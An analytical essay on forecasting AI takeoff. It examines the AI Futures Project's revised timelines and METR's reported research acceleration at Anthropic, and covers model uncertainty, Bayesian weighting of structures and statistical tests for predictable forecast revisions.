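Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the parameters and the equations. They called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The first possible error they list concerns coding by AIs that are close to AC. The model limits the effect of this coding because coders still have to wait for experiments to run, and because Kokotajlo had started from a coding uplift of only 2.

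Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links, which helps to locate the possible errors:

- Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ECI produced a large rise in labour.
- More labour produces more total research effort. A doubling of speed from labour rules out the view that scarce computing power for experiments already limits research severely. The limit could still come later, so Davidson changes his mind only a little here.
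- More research effort produces better AI. Part of the recent speed-up happened because progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and this suggests a stronger link.

In a version revised on 18 November, Davidson leaves open whether the first link is stronger because of coding or because of other research skills. The two explanations imply different changes to the model. Raising the parameter for current coding uplift brings AC closer. Finding that AIs choose better experiments would bring SAR closer as well.

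### Was the revision of 2025 a mistake?

The largest item in the December 2025 breakdown was a lower estimate of the speed-up from AI before full coding automation, which moved the SC forecast about two years later. Eleven months after that, METR reported a speed-up to which the revised model had given a very low probability. One might conclude that the group should have kept the April model.

The April model's own numbers allow a rough test of this. With Lifland's median values, counting from April 2025, its formulas imply the following AI-driven acceleration of overall progress in early November 2026:

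| Version of the April 2025 model | Doublings get shorter | Steady doublings |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| With only the coding bug fixed | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Implied by METR's report | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The run behind the published date of January 2027 had a figure of 3.2, far above METR's estimate. Weakening the early speed-ups therefore moved that run in the right direction. Fixing the bug alone lowers the figure to 1.5, close to METR's estimate, which gives some support to the view that the later corrections made the speed-ups too low.

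But this doesn't show that the correction for diminishing returns was wrong. The correction describes how much progress a given increase in research effort brings. METR's public figures cover progress, but nobody outside Anthropic has a reliable measure of effort. A model with diminishing returns can still produce an acceleration of 1.7 if AI speeds up labour by a factor of 6 to 10 instead of 2. Cotra makes this argument, inferring from diminishing returns that the labour speed-up must be very large. A model without the correction would need a smaller labour speed-up to explain the same acceleration.

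The bug was a mistake regardless of what happened in 2026. The broken formula implied that AI assistance had slowed research in 2022, even though the steady-doubling run came close to the right answer at 1.5. The revision's other large changes, on experiment compute and on slower growth in chips and staff, concern different parts of the model, which METR's headline estimate hardly tests.

The group seems to have left too little probability for fast speed-ups. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little empirical evidence about takeoff within the next year. With so little evidence, a chance below 4% for a speed-up of 1.7 in the most aggressive version looks too low, especially as the sources' estimates of current uplift ranged from 1.04 to 4.

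### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI assistance. The best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have gained from the same method a year later.

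The first part of this account has independent support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The account would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI had sped up during METR's baseline period.

METR partly allows for this, because it accepts that other causes contributed in late 2025 and credits AI mainly with the continuing acceleration. Its reasons are redacted. Future scores could help separate the explanations. If a new training method caused the change, Anthropic's growth should stay near its new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance caused it, Anthropic's growth should keep accelerating, and other companies with similar AIs should speed up again.

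Even if nostalgebraist is right, the effect on takeoff forecasts is mixed. Davidson notes that people who doubt that AI supplied the extra labour must explain the faster progress another way. If research became more productive, the link from effort to better AI is stronger than they thought, which also makes a later acceleration more likely.

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but became less comfortable with it over the following weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main explanation, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. In the simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, four times as much experiment compute doubles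 research effort without any help from AI.

The forecast is sensitive to how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the share were 40% instead of 80%, the AI-driven part would be 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.36 instead of 1.72. The faster trend would be just as real, but it would depend on Anthropic continuing to add computing power for experiments.

### Objections to forecasting superintelligence from this evidence

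Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI is a further milestone on the same path, so faster AI research brings it closer. People with longer timelines often doubt this step because they think progress outside AI research will have to wait for things like data from other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about this step.

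This is a good objection to reading the November update as a forecast of superintelligence in 2027. It is weaker against the forecast for SAR, and the group had already partly separated the two by calling SAR likely and giving TED-AI 35–65%. Most of the support for the TED-AI figure comes from the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious about SAR too, putting its chance in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but agrees that shorter timelines are warranted.

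In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI, which show the length of real research tasks that AIs complete with 80% success. Time horizons estimated from the same AIs' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

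A constant gap would matter less than these ratios suggest. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a delay of 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If the doubling time is longer for real tasks than for benchmark tasks, the delay keeps increasing.

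Naam's evidence counts most directly against forecasts that extrapolate time horizons. The AI Futures Project had reduced its reliance on time horizons in August, and its November update rests mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic. AI with short horizons on real tasks could also be speeding up research a lot today, because researchers can divide their work into short pieces and check the results. But SAR has to replace the researchers, including those who divide up the work. The slow growth in OpenAI's internal horizon is therefore a better reason to doubt SAR in 2027 than to doubt METR's estimate of the current acceleration.

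## How far to trust a takeoff model after a structural revision

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved several years later and then most of the way back. The group had found real mistakes in its first model. But less than a year after the group released its second, METR reported an acceleration that had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version. A reader of the December 2025 revision could have concluded that the new date deserved more trust because the modellers had fixed their errors, or that a forecast which moves five years on little new data has too narrow a range and the new version probably contains further errors.

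A correction to a takeoff model's structure can improve its central date and also show that the range around that date was too narrow.

### Corrections and choices

The case for more trust is strongest when modellers can show that the old version was wrong without appealing to the date it forecast. For example, an interpolation bug made the April 2025 model imply that AI assistance had slowed research in 2022. People should accept the fix whether they expect automated coding next year or in 2060.

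Other parts of the same revision, such as the less optimistic curve for early speed-ups from AI, were choices between plausible assumptions. Such choices give less reason for confidence, because the modellers may reasonably choose differently next year.

How people found the faults also matters. Software engineers can roughly estimate how many faults a review missed by having two people check the same code separately. Suppose one finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer catches 40% of all faults, the 8 they found imply a total of 20. Together the two reviewers found 14, so about 6 remain.

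The overlap between reviewers' findings is informative, but an estimate of the total number of faults based on it is usually too low, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. A wrong assumption about diminishing returns, for example, is much harder to spot than a typing error. When an outsider ran the model backward, it exposed a bug that the AI Futures Project had missed, which was a reason to expect that more checking would find more bugs.

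### How wide the range should have been

A forecaster's range should cover their own later corrections as well as unexpected events. Suppose a model predicts 2027 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and revising its structure then moves the date to 2032, a shift of 2.5 standard deviations. If the range had followed a normal distribution and covered every source of error, a shift this large would happen only about 1% of the time. The old range therefore almost certainly left out the uncertainty about structure.

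In 1995 the statistician David Draper gave a formula for putting it back:

total variance = average variance within models + variance between models

or, with a weight wᵢ for each model,

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation from model i, and μ is the weighted mean of the μᵢ. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two structures, one centred on 2027 and the other on 2032, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The variance within each model is 4. Each centre is 2.5 years from the overall mean of 2029.5, so the variance between the models is 6.25. The total variance is 10.25, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2 years.

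| Weight on the 2032 structure | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2029.5 | 3.2 years | 36% |
| 80% | 2031.0 | 2.8 years | 16% |
| 100% | 2032.0 | 2.0 years | 2% |

The last column matters most to someone who must prepare for an early date. Dropping the 2027 structure entirely cuts the chance of arrival before 2028 from 16% to 2%, although the mean moves by only one year.

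A formula with a known bug deserves no weight, but the repaired formula may still be a reasonable alternative. With the bug fixed, the fast case of the April 2025 model came fairly close to the acceleration implied by METR's report, so a forecaster who had kept some weight on it would have been less surprised. However, the repaired model may have matched for the wrong reason, because it still ignored diminishing returns.

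Draper's formula covers only the structures that somebody has written down, and it will understate the variance between models that share equations or were derived from the same earlier model. A standard deviation is also a poor summary of a lopsided forecast, so it is better to pool the simulations from all the models and report percentiles.

People who share a model can still disagree about the range of likely dates. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues each gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder (AC) arriving by a date in the first half of 2027. But Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of AC arriving after April 2030, while Brendan Halstead gave the same chance of it arriving after January 2050 and Lifland after October 2070. Someone who read only Kokotajlo's forecast would have missed most of the uncertainty about a late arrival.

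Forecasts differ even more outside the group. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, so the decision to make one hardly depends on which model is right.

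### One assumption at a time

Readers can learn a lot about a model by changing one structural assumption and leaving the rest alone. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has 33 parameters, one of which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, changing that parameter alone could move the model's forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049.

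This 21-year difference is about four times as large as the whole revision of December 2025. As a crude illustration, if a forecaster gives 90% probability to the early date and 10% to the late one, the forecast has a standard deviation of 21 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 6.3 years, before adding any other uncertainty.

A different assumption matters for dates after AC. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the November 2026 model that divides research judgement into two skills. When an experiment on small AIs finds an improvement, only part of the gain carries over to a full-sized AI, and the variant calls that share *transfer*. A higher score may still not make the AI more useful or original, and *validity* describes how well the score tracks that real value.

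Suppose a small experiment gains 10 points, transfer is 60% and validity is 50%. The real gain is then 3 points. Raising transfer to 100% would bring it to 5, the most that better transfer alone can achieve. Companies can check transfer fairly quickly by training the larger AI. Validity is harder to check, so training may improve it more slowly.

The AI Futures Model assumes that research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, roughly the gap between a median researcher and the best in a thousand. ronbodkin keeps this rate for transfer but assumes only 0.5 for validity, which puts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in February 2029. Setting validity back to 3 moves the date to June 2027. Cutting the validity rate to a sixth delays TED-AI by only 20 months because progress keeps accelerating, so the AIs make several years of 2025-pace progress in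 much less calendar time.

Is there evidence that the two skills differ so much? AIs do well when results are easy to check. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AIs on designing experiments for fixed research problems, one at a time, while a separate AI wrote all the code. An AI that matches the best human expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's taste. By this measure, the best AI, Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the expert's taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

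Results differ for judgements that nobody can check with an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AIs to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

These tests support the idea that hard-to-check judgement lags behind, but they don't establish the rate of 0.5. TASTE's headline comparison measures the level of judgement at one date, while the variant needs the speed at which it improves. Even on TasteVal, that speed depends on the measure. Measured by computing power saved, taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by the AIs' final performance, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

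The wording of a question can change an input in the same way. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even if the figure were 7, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AIs. Tadepalli's reasoning is that larger teams work less efficiently. If doubling the speed takes four times the staff, a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times the staff.

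When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3. Some of the gap between 12 and 1.3 may be real, because the companies differ and OpenAI compared frontier AI with an older AI, not with no AI. But a forecaster who relies on only one of these surveys could be badly wrong about how much AI is helping.

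Changing one assumption at a time also misses their combined effects. In METR's simpler model, changing either of the two most important parameters alone doesn't easily push the date past 2036, but changing both can.

### Is a simpler model safer?

METR's alternative has 8 parameters, and Kwa built and wrote it up in about 15 hours. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the speed-up of labour is

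1 / (1 − f)

If AI can do half the tasks, labour goes twice as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast. The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. Software efficiency S then grows at the rate

S′/S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β, as before, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

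The date depends mainly on β and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The model doesn't take the time horizon as an input, so it doesn't include the assumption that moved AC by 21 years. METR also concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

Short models are less likely to contain a serious mistake and are easier to check. If each parameter and its surrounding code has a 3% chance of containing a serious mistake, a model with 33 parameters has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a model with 8 has a 22% chance. Readers can also follow every step of a short model, so they are more likely to notice when a result makes no sense.

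But leaving out an uncertain mechanism does not remove the uncertainty. The simple model excludes ever-easier doublings and a separate effect from research taste, which amounts to fixing both at one setting, and its results are steadier partly for that reason. Kwa describes these assumptions as deliberately conservative. The simple model's agreement with the AI Futures Model is also weak support, because it is based on that model and uses much the same equation for software progress.

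In February METR considered a test on past data infeasible, since AI automated little research before 2025. METR's November 2026 assessment at Anthropic allows a rough test. With every parameter in the middle of its stated range, f rises from 0.375 in January 2026 to about 0.56 in November, which makes labour 2.3 times as fast. Because labour has a small exponent, software progress is about 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, while the assessment implies a figure above 2. Even the fastest end of every range gives about 2, so the simple model would not have predicted the assessment's result either.

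A detailed model that separates coding, research taste and experiment compute can use evidence about each, and after a surprise the modellers can examine specific links. It can also forecast takeoff, which the simple model can't do because it leaves out superhuman research taste. It makes sense to build both. If their forecasts differ, the modellers can look for the mechanism responsible and ask whether they have evidence for it. If the forecasts agree, readers shouldn't treat the two dates as independent.

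### When new inputs do the work

A forecast can also miss badly even when the model's structure holds up. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate 100%. Davidson estimated how much additional effective compute this would require. The model splits research on software and hardware into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, research speeds up, which increases effective compute and lets AI automate still more tasks.

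With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With updated inputs, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The new data therefore moved the forecast roughly a decade earlier. The December 2025 revision moved the AI Futures Project's date later by about half as much.

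A reader who rejected the structure because of its late date would have discarded equations that now give a fairly mainstream one. A well-documented model with separate inputs makes this kind of repair easy. But faster growth in computing power brings the date forward in almost any model of this type, so the update provides little evidence of whether Davidson was right about how automation speeds up research.

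### Allowing for errors nobody has found

Lifland has twice set his own dates later than his model's, partly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about. The first time, in April 2025, this worked well. By his account, the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and his own was 2030. When the group later corrected the model's time-horizon version, its median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, close to his 2030 median.

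In December 2025 he again moved his median for AC, from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because he expected data shortages that the model ignored. This time, later evidence went against the change. By April, agentic coding had progressed faster than the AI Futures Project expected, and by November he thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

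Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but other forecasters' records help. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the most wrong. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

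| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

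Experts who corrected for recent surprises still underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AIs would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected more than 100 hours. The new measurement behind this change was very uncertain (about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66), but ten months of the year remained.

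These misses share a cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The fast trend continued, so forecasts on many measures were too slow. If progress had slowed, they might all have missed in the other direction. Most of the measures are benchmarks or revenue, and none is a takeoff milestone. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point.

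The record of *AI 2027* counts in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it describes for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August the group put the pace at 70–90%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because most others missed by more. It was too slow on some measures, including revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

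The record supports moving an unusually early AI forecast somewhat later and most others earlier. A forecaster can justify a shift by naming something the model leaves out that would clearly move the forecast earlier or later, such as data shortages or the automation of hardware research. Unknown errors could move it either way, so the better response to them is to widen the range at both ends.

Lifland and colleagues published the latest update quickly in November and warned that it might contain modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They may be right, but in 2025 the group at first underestimated how much a critique would change its forecast.

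### A checklist for a revised takeoff forecast

After a revision, the ranking of what caused the forecast to change can be more reliable than the forecast date itself. If the model omits something that would delay both the old and the new date by two years, both dates are wrong but the difference between them is still right.

For the date:

- Check what the number is. It could be a mode, a median or a median-parameter run, and it may assume that nobody slows AI development.
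- Run the model backwards, or look for someone who has. If it gives impossible values for past years, ignore the date until the modellers fix the fault.
- Find the single assumption that moves the date most. If a reasonable person could choose the other setting, quote both dates.
- Look for an estimate from a model with different equations, not just different parameters.

For the ranking of causes:

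- Ask whether the modellers ran the old and new structures on the same data. Without those runs, treat the ranking as their opinion.
- Move the debatable items to the other side and see whether the order changes. In the December 2025 breakdown, structure accounts for about 3 years and data for 0.6. Counting the slower projections for chips and staff as data still leaves structure ahead, by 3 to 1.6.
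- Change the starting run as well. If the comparison begins with steady doublings, structure falls to about 1.3 years. It then still leads the measured data, but not the data and projections combined.

For the range of outcomes:

- See whether the new date was inside the old range. If it was far outside with little new data, the new range is probably too narrow as well, unless the modellers have changed how they calculate it.
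- Check whether the range combines several structures or only varies the parameters of one. In the second case, add the variance between models, even if the weights are rough.
- Compare the ranges of several people who use the same model, especially at the late end.
- Keep some probability for a structure that nobody has proposed yet, and increase it whenever an observation arrives that every existing version considered very unlikely.

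## Deciding when to change the data, the parameters or the structure

Modellers who doubt their forecast can bring in new data, re-estimate the parameters or rewrite the equations. They should usually try these in that order, because outsiders can check a data update most easily and a new equation gives modellers the most room to choose the answer.

### Routine updates

Modellers should refresh the data on dates fixed in advance, changing nothing else, and save the result before making other changes. Otherwise they may update only when the news is exciting or when they dislike the current forecast. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was tentatively planning quarterly updates. Other work delayed the second update until August, and METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted an extra one in November. Extra updates after major news are sensible if the modellers say what prompted them.

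A data update should cover every input, including the less visible ones. According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead noted in August that nobody had updated the model's input series since December, and that he had become more optimistic about AI spending in that time. Updating those series would therefore probably have moved the model's dates earlier.

New figures may also need correcting later. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise*, studied this problem in early estimates of US national output. If statisticians make the best use of what they know, later corrections reflect new information and nobody can predict them. If an early figure is the true value plus a random error, unusually high figures will tend to be revised down, so forecasters should discount them immediately. Forecasters can also ask which of these cases applies to the first time horizon published for a new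 AI.

The next step is to re-estimate the parameters that the new evidence affects. In August, early results from a test of AIs' research taste led Lifland to raise his estimate of its rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo left his estimate at 3 because it was already higher. But if a supposedly constant parameter moves in the same direction at every update, as trend growth did in some output-gap models, the equation is probably wrong.

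### Four reasons to change the structure

Changing the structure should need a reason that the modellers can state in a sentence.

The clearest reason to change a model is that it contains an error. The modellers have to show that the code doesn't do what they intended or that an equation contradicts known facts, and they should then fix the error whichever way the forecast date moves. Searching for errors evenly is harder, because people who check their code only when a date looks too early will mostly find bugs that make dates too early.

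An approximation can also become an error as the world changes. The AI Futures Model used to treat the current pace of progress as what humans would have achieved without AI. This did little harm while AI sped up progress only slightly, but by August 2026 it would have made automated coding arrive too early in the model, so its developers removed it. Modellers can catch such problems sooner if they write down when each approximation will stop being safe.

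Repeated misses outside the stated interval are another reason to revise a model. With ten independent forecasts and well-calibrated 90% intervals, three or more misses happen by chance about 7% of the time, and four or more about 1%. Ten forecasts about the same few AIs are not independent, though, so four misses may come from only one or two separate failures. Modellers can widen the intervals at once, and use an intercept correction or a pool of models while they look for the cause.

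Modellers may also find a better quantity to measure. Cotra explains that METR's time horizons have become less informative for the newest AIs because the test has few very long tasks, and METR often has to guess how long those would take a human. A replacement also needs a clearer link to the milestone being forecast. In the December 2025 model, Lifland's median time horizon for an Automated Coder (AC) was 125 years, while Kokotajlo's was three years. The gap is more than five doublings, which would take about two and a half years at a steady 5.5 months each.

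Kokotajlo's simple calculation puts AC at a coding uplift of 20, while the full model puts it at 32 in the median case. With his starting uplift of 2 and doubling time of five months, that difference moves the forecast by only three and a half months. But uplift is harder to measure than time horizons, so it makes sense to forecast with both for a while and give each a weight.

The remaining reason, a new argument about mechanism, is the easiest to misuse, because people can nearly always find an argument for a date they already prefer. Before changing an equation, modellers should estimate how far the change would move the forecast and work out what else the change implies, preferably about the past. Adding the new mechanism as an option is also better than deleting the old equation.

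After the December release, a physicist objected to the idea that an AI's time horizon could become infinite, arguing that any AI is a finite system and that even chess programs far better than humans can't solve infinitely long puzzles. The AI Futures Project still preferred to assume that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, but it called the objection reasonable and pointed out that users could represent it by setting one parameter to 1. Users can then see how many years the change moves the forecast.

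Another reader argued that METR tests AIs with fairly basic software tools, so an AI with better tools might automate coding at a shorter measured horizon. The group thought this concern was valid but too small to justify the work of estimating it. Modellers have to leave out many small effects like this one, and publishing a list of them would help readers who think one of them is large.

### A Bayesian example with an uncertain measurement

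Modellers who have two plausible structures can give each a weight and let the evidence change the weights. In this invented example, the old structure has a weight of 0.7 and a rival has 0.3. A new observation then arrives, to which the old structure had given a 4% chance and the rival 30%. By Bayes' rule, the rival's new weight is

0.3 × 0.30 / (0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.04) = 0.090 / 0.118 = 76%

The observation was 7.5 times as likely under the rival, which is enough to overturn the original preference. The starting weight still matters, since a rival that began at 10% would have ended at 45%.

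This calculation takes the measurement at face value. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the measurement is uninformative, meaning that the reading depends on something other than what the forecasters want to measure. In that case, the chance of this particular reading is 17% under either structure. The chance of the reading becomes

old structure: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 10.5%

rival: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 23.5%

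| | Old structure | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the observation | 70% | 30% |
| Weight after, if the measurement is reliable | 24% | 76% |
| Weight after, if it may be uninformative | 51% | 49% |

The observation is now only 2.2 times as likely under the rival, so the two structures end up almost equally probable. The reading also raises the chance that the measurement is uninformative from 50% to 59%, because a reading this surprising is more likely to come from a faulty measurement than from a sound one.

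Forecasters who doubt a measurement should include that doubt in the calculation, rather than ignoring the measurement or accepting it in full. The doubt then reduces the change in the weights, but in this example the rival still gains 19 percentage points.

A second measurement can then help more than further argument about the first. If another evaluator gets the same reading using a method with an independent 50% chance of being uninformative, the rival's weight rises to 68%. A repeat by the first evaluator would add less, because it would probably share any fault in the method. This matters for evidence like METR's assessment of Anthropic, where outsiders can't see most of the reasoning.

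### Foreseeable revisions

Someone who forecasts 2032 today but expects to forecast 2030 after the next data release already has a reason to say 2030. More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

p(today) = expected value of p(later)

For example, a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of being reached before 2029. The next measurement has a 40% chance of showing fast progress, which would raise the forecast to 45%, and a 60% chance of showing slow progress, which would lower it to 20%. The average is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%, so the forecast is consistent. If the forecaster would stay at 30% after a slow result, the average would be 36%, and today's 30% would be too low.

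Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) explain in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that a series with this property is a *martingale*. Their definition of a well-calibrated series also requires each forecast to use at least the information behind the earlier ones. A modeller who drops an old data source during a redesign therefore needs to show that it no longer matters.

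The rule concerns the average revision, which can differ from the most likely one. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving this year, spread evenly over the months. There is a 95% chance that it won't arrive by July, in which case the forecast for the year falls to 5.3%. There is a 5% chance that it will, which raises the forecast to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two forecasts still average 10%.

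The rule also doesn't apply to medians, which AI forecasters usually publish. A forecaster might think a milestone will arrive in 2028 (40% chance), 2031 (35%) or 2045 (25%), and that next year's evidence will reveal which year is correct. The median today is 2031, but the probability-weighted average of next year's possible medians is 2033.3. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to move more than two years later without having made any mistake.

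Forecasters can avoid this problem by tracking the probability that the event will happen before a fixed date. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, study series of this kind, including forecasts of who will win basketball games. If the probabilities move too much, Foster and Stine's filter can reduce the excess movement and the average squared error without changing the original model.

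### Old evidence and missing models

The expected-revision rule assumes that forecasters have already drawn every conclusion from the facts they have. Real forecasters haven't, which leads to what the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980 as the *problem of old evidence*. Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained the discrepancy. Physicists regard this as strong support for Einstein's theory. But a fact that everyone already knows has a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule it can't change the weight of any theory.

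One common answer, which Daniel Garber proposed in 1983, is that physicists, who already knew about Mercury's orbit, learned in 1915 that general relativity implied it.

Modellers often learn in the same way. The April 2025 model implied from the start that AI had slowed research in 2022, but nobody knew this until titotal ran it backwards. The forecast then changed without any new observation of the world. A perfect reasoner would never make such a revision, so the change breaks the strict form of the rule. Real forecasters can still follow a weaker version. They may expect to find mistakes, but if they expect most of the corrections to push the date later, they should move it later now. Lifland did roughly this in April 2025, when he set his own date later than the model's.

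The problem is more serious when none of the forecaster's structures is right. The forecaster calculates the expected revision from those structures, so it can be zero even when an outsider can correctly predict the next change. After 2008, for example, the standard economic model kept forecasting a rebound that someone with a better model had no reason to expect. Bayes' rule can't supply the missing structure, and it can't raise a structure's weight from zero. When someone thinks of a new structure, the forecaster has to choose a weight for it and take that weight from the others. Neither Bayes' rule nor the expected-revision rule determines how large that weight should be.

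### Tests for revising too little or too much

Readers can check a forecaster's record for predictable revisions before the forecast event happens. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether revisions to a forecast were correlated with earlier revisions to the same forecast. The correlation should be zero if forecasters use news fully as it arrives. It was positive in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices.

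A positive correlation between successive revisions usually means that a forecaster revises too slowly. If news justifies a two-year delay but the forecaster adds half a year in each of the next four quarters, anyone who sees the first step can predict the other three. A negative correlation suggests that the forecaster overreacts and then has to reverse.

An earlier study by Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. They may have had good reason to worry about their reputation. One reader told the AI Futures Project that they trusted it somewhat less because it had moved a pivotal date from 2027 to 2031. A forecaster who spreads a justified revision over a year to protect their reputation may look steadier but will be less accurate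 in the meantime.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that can also detect too much revision. It uses two quantities, where p is the probability of an event:

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

For a forecaster who updates correctly, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. For example, the chance of two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero, and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then moves to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is therefore 0.1875, which equals the fall in uncertainty.

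The equality follows from the expected-revision rule. In a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The second bracket averages zero when revisions can't be predicted in advance. The first bracket is zero at p = 50%, so the test can't detect a bad revision that starts from 50%.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events in 2011–2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

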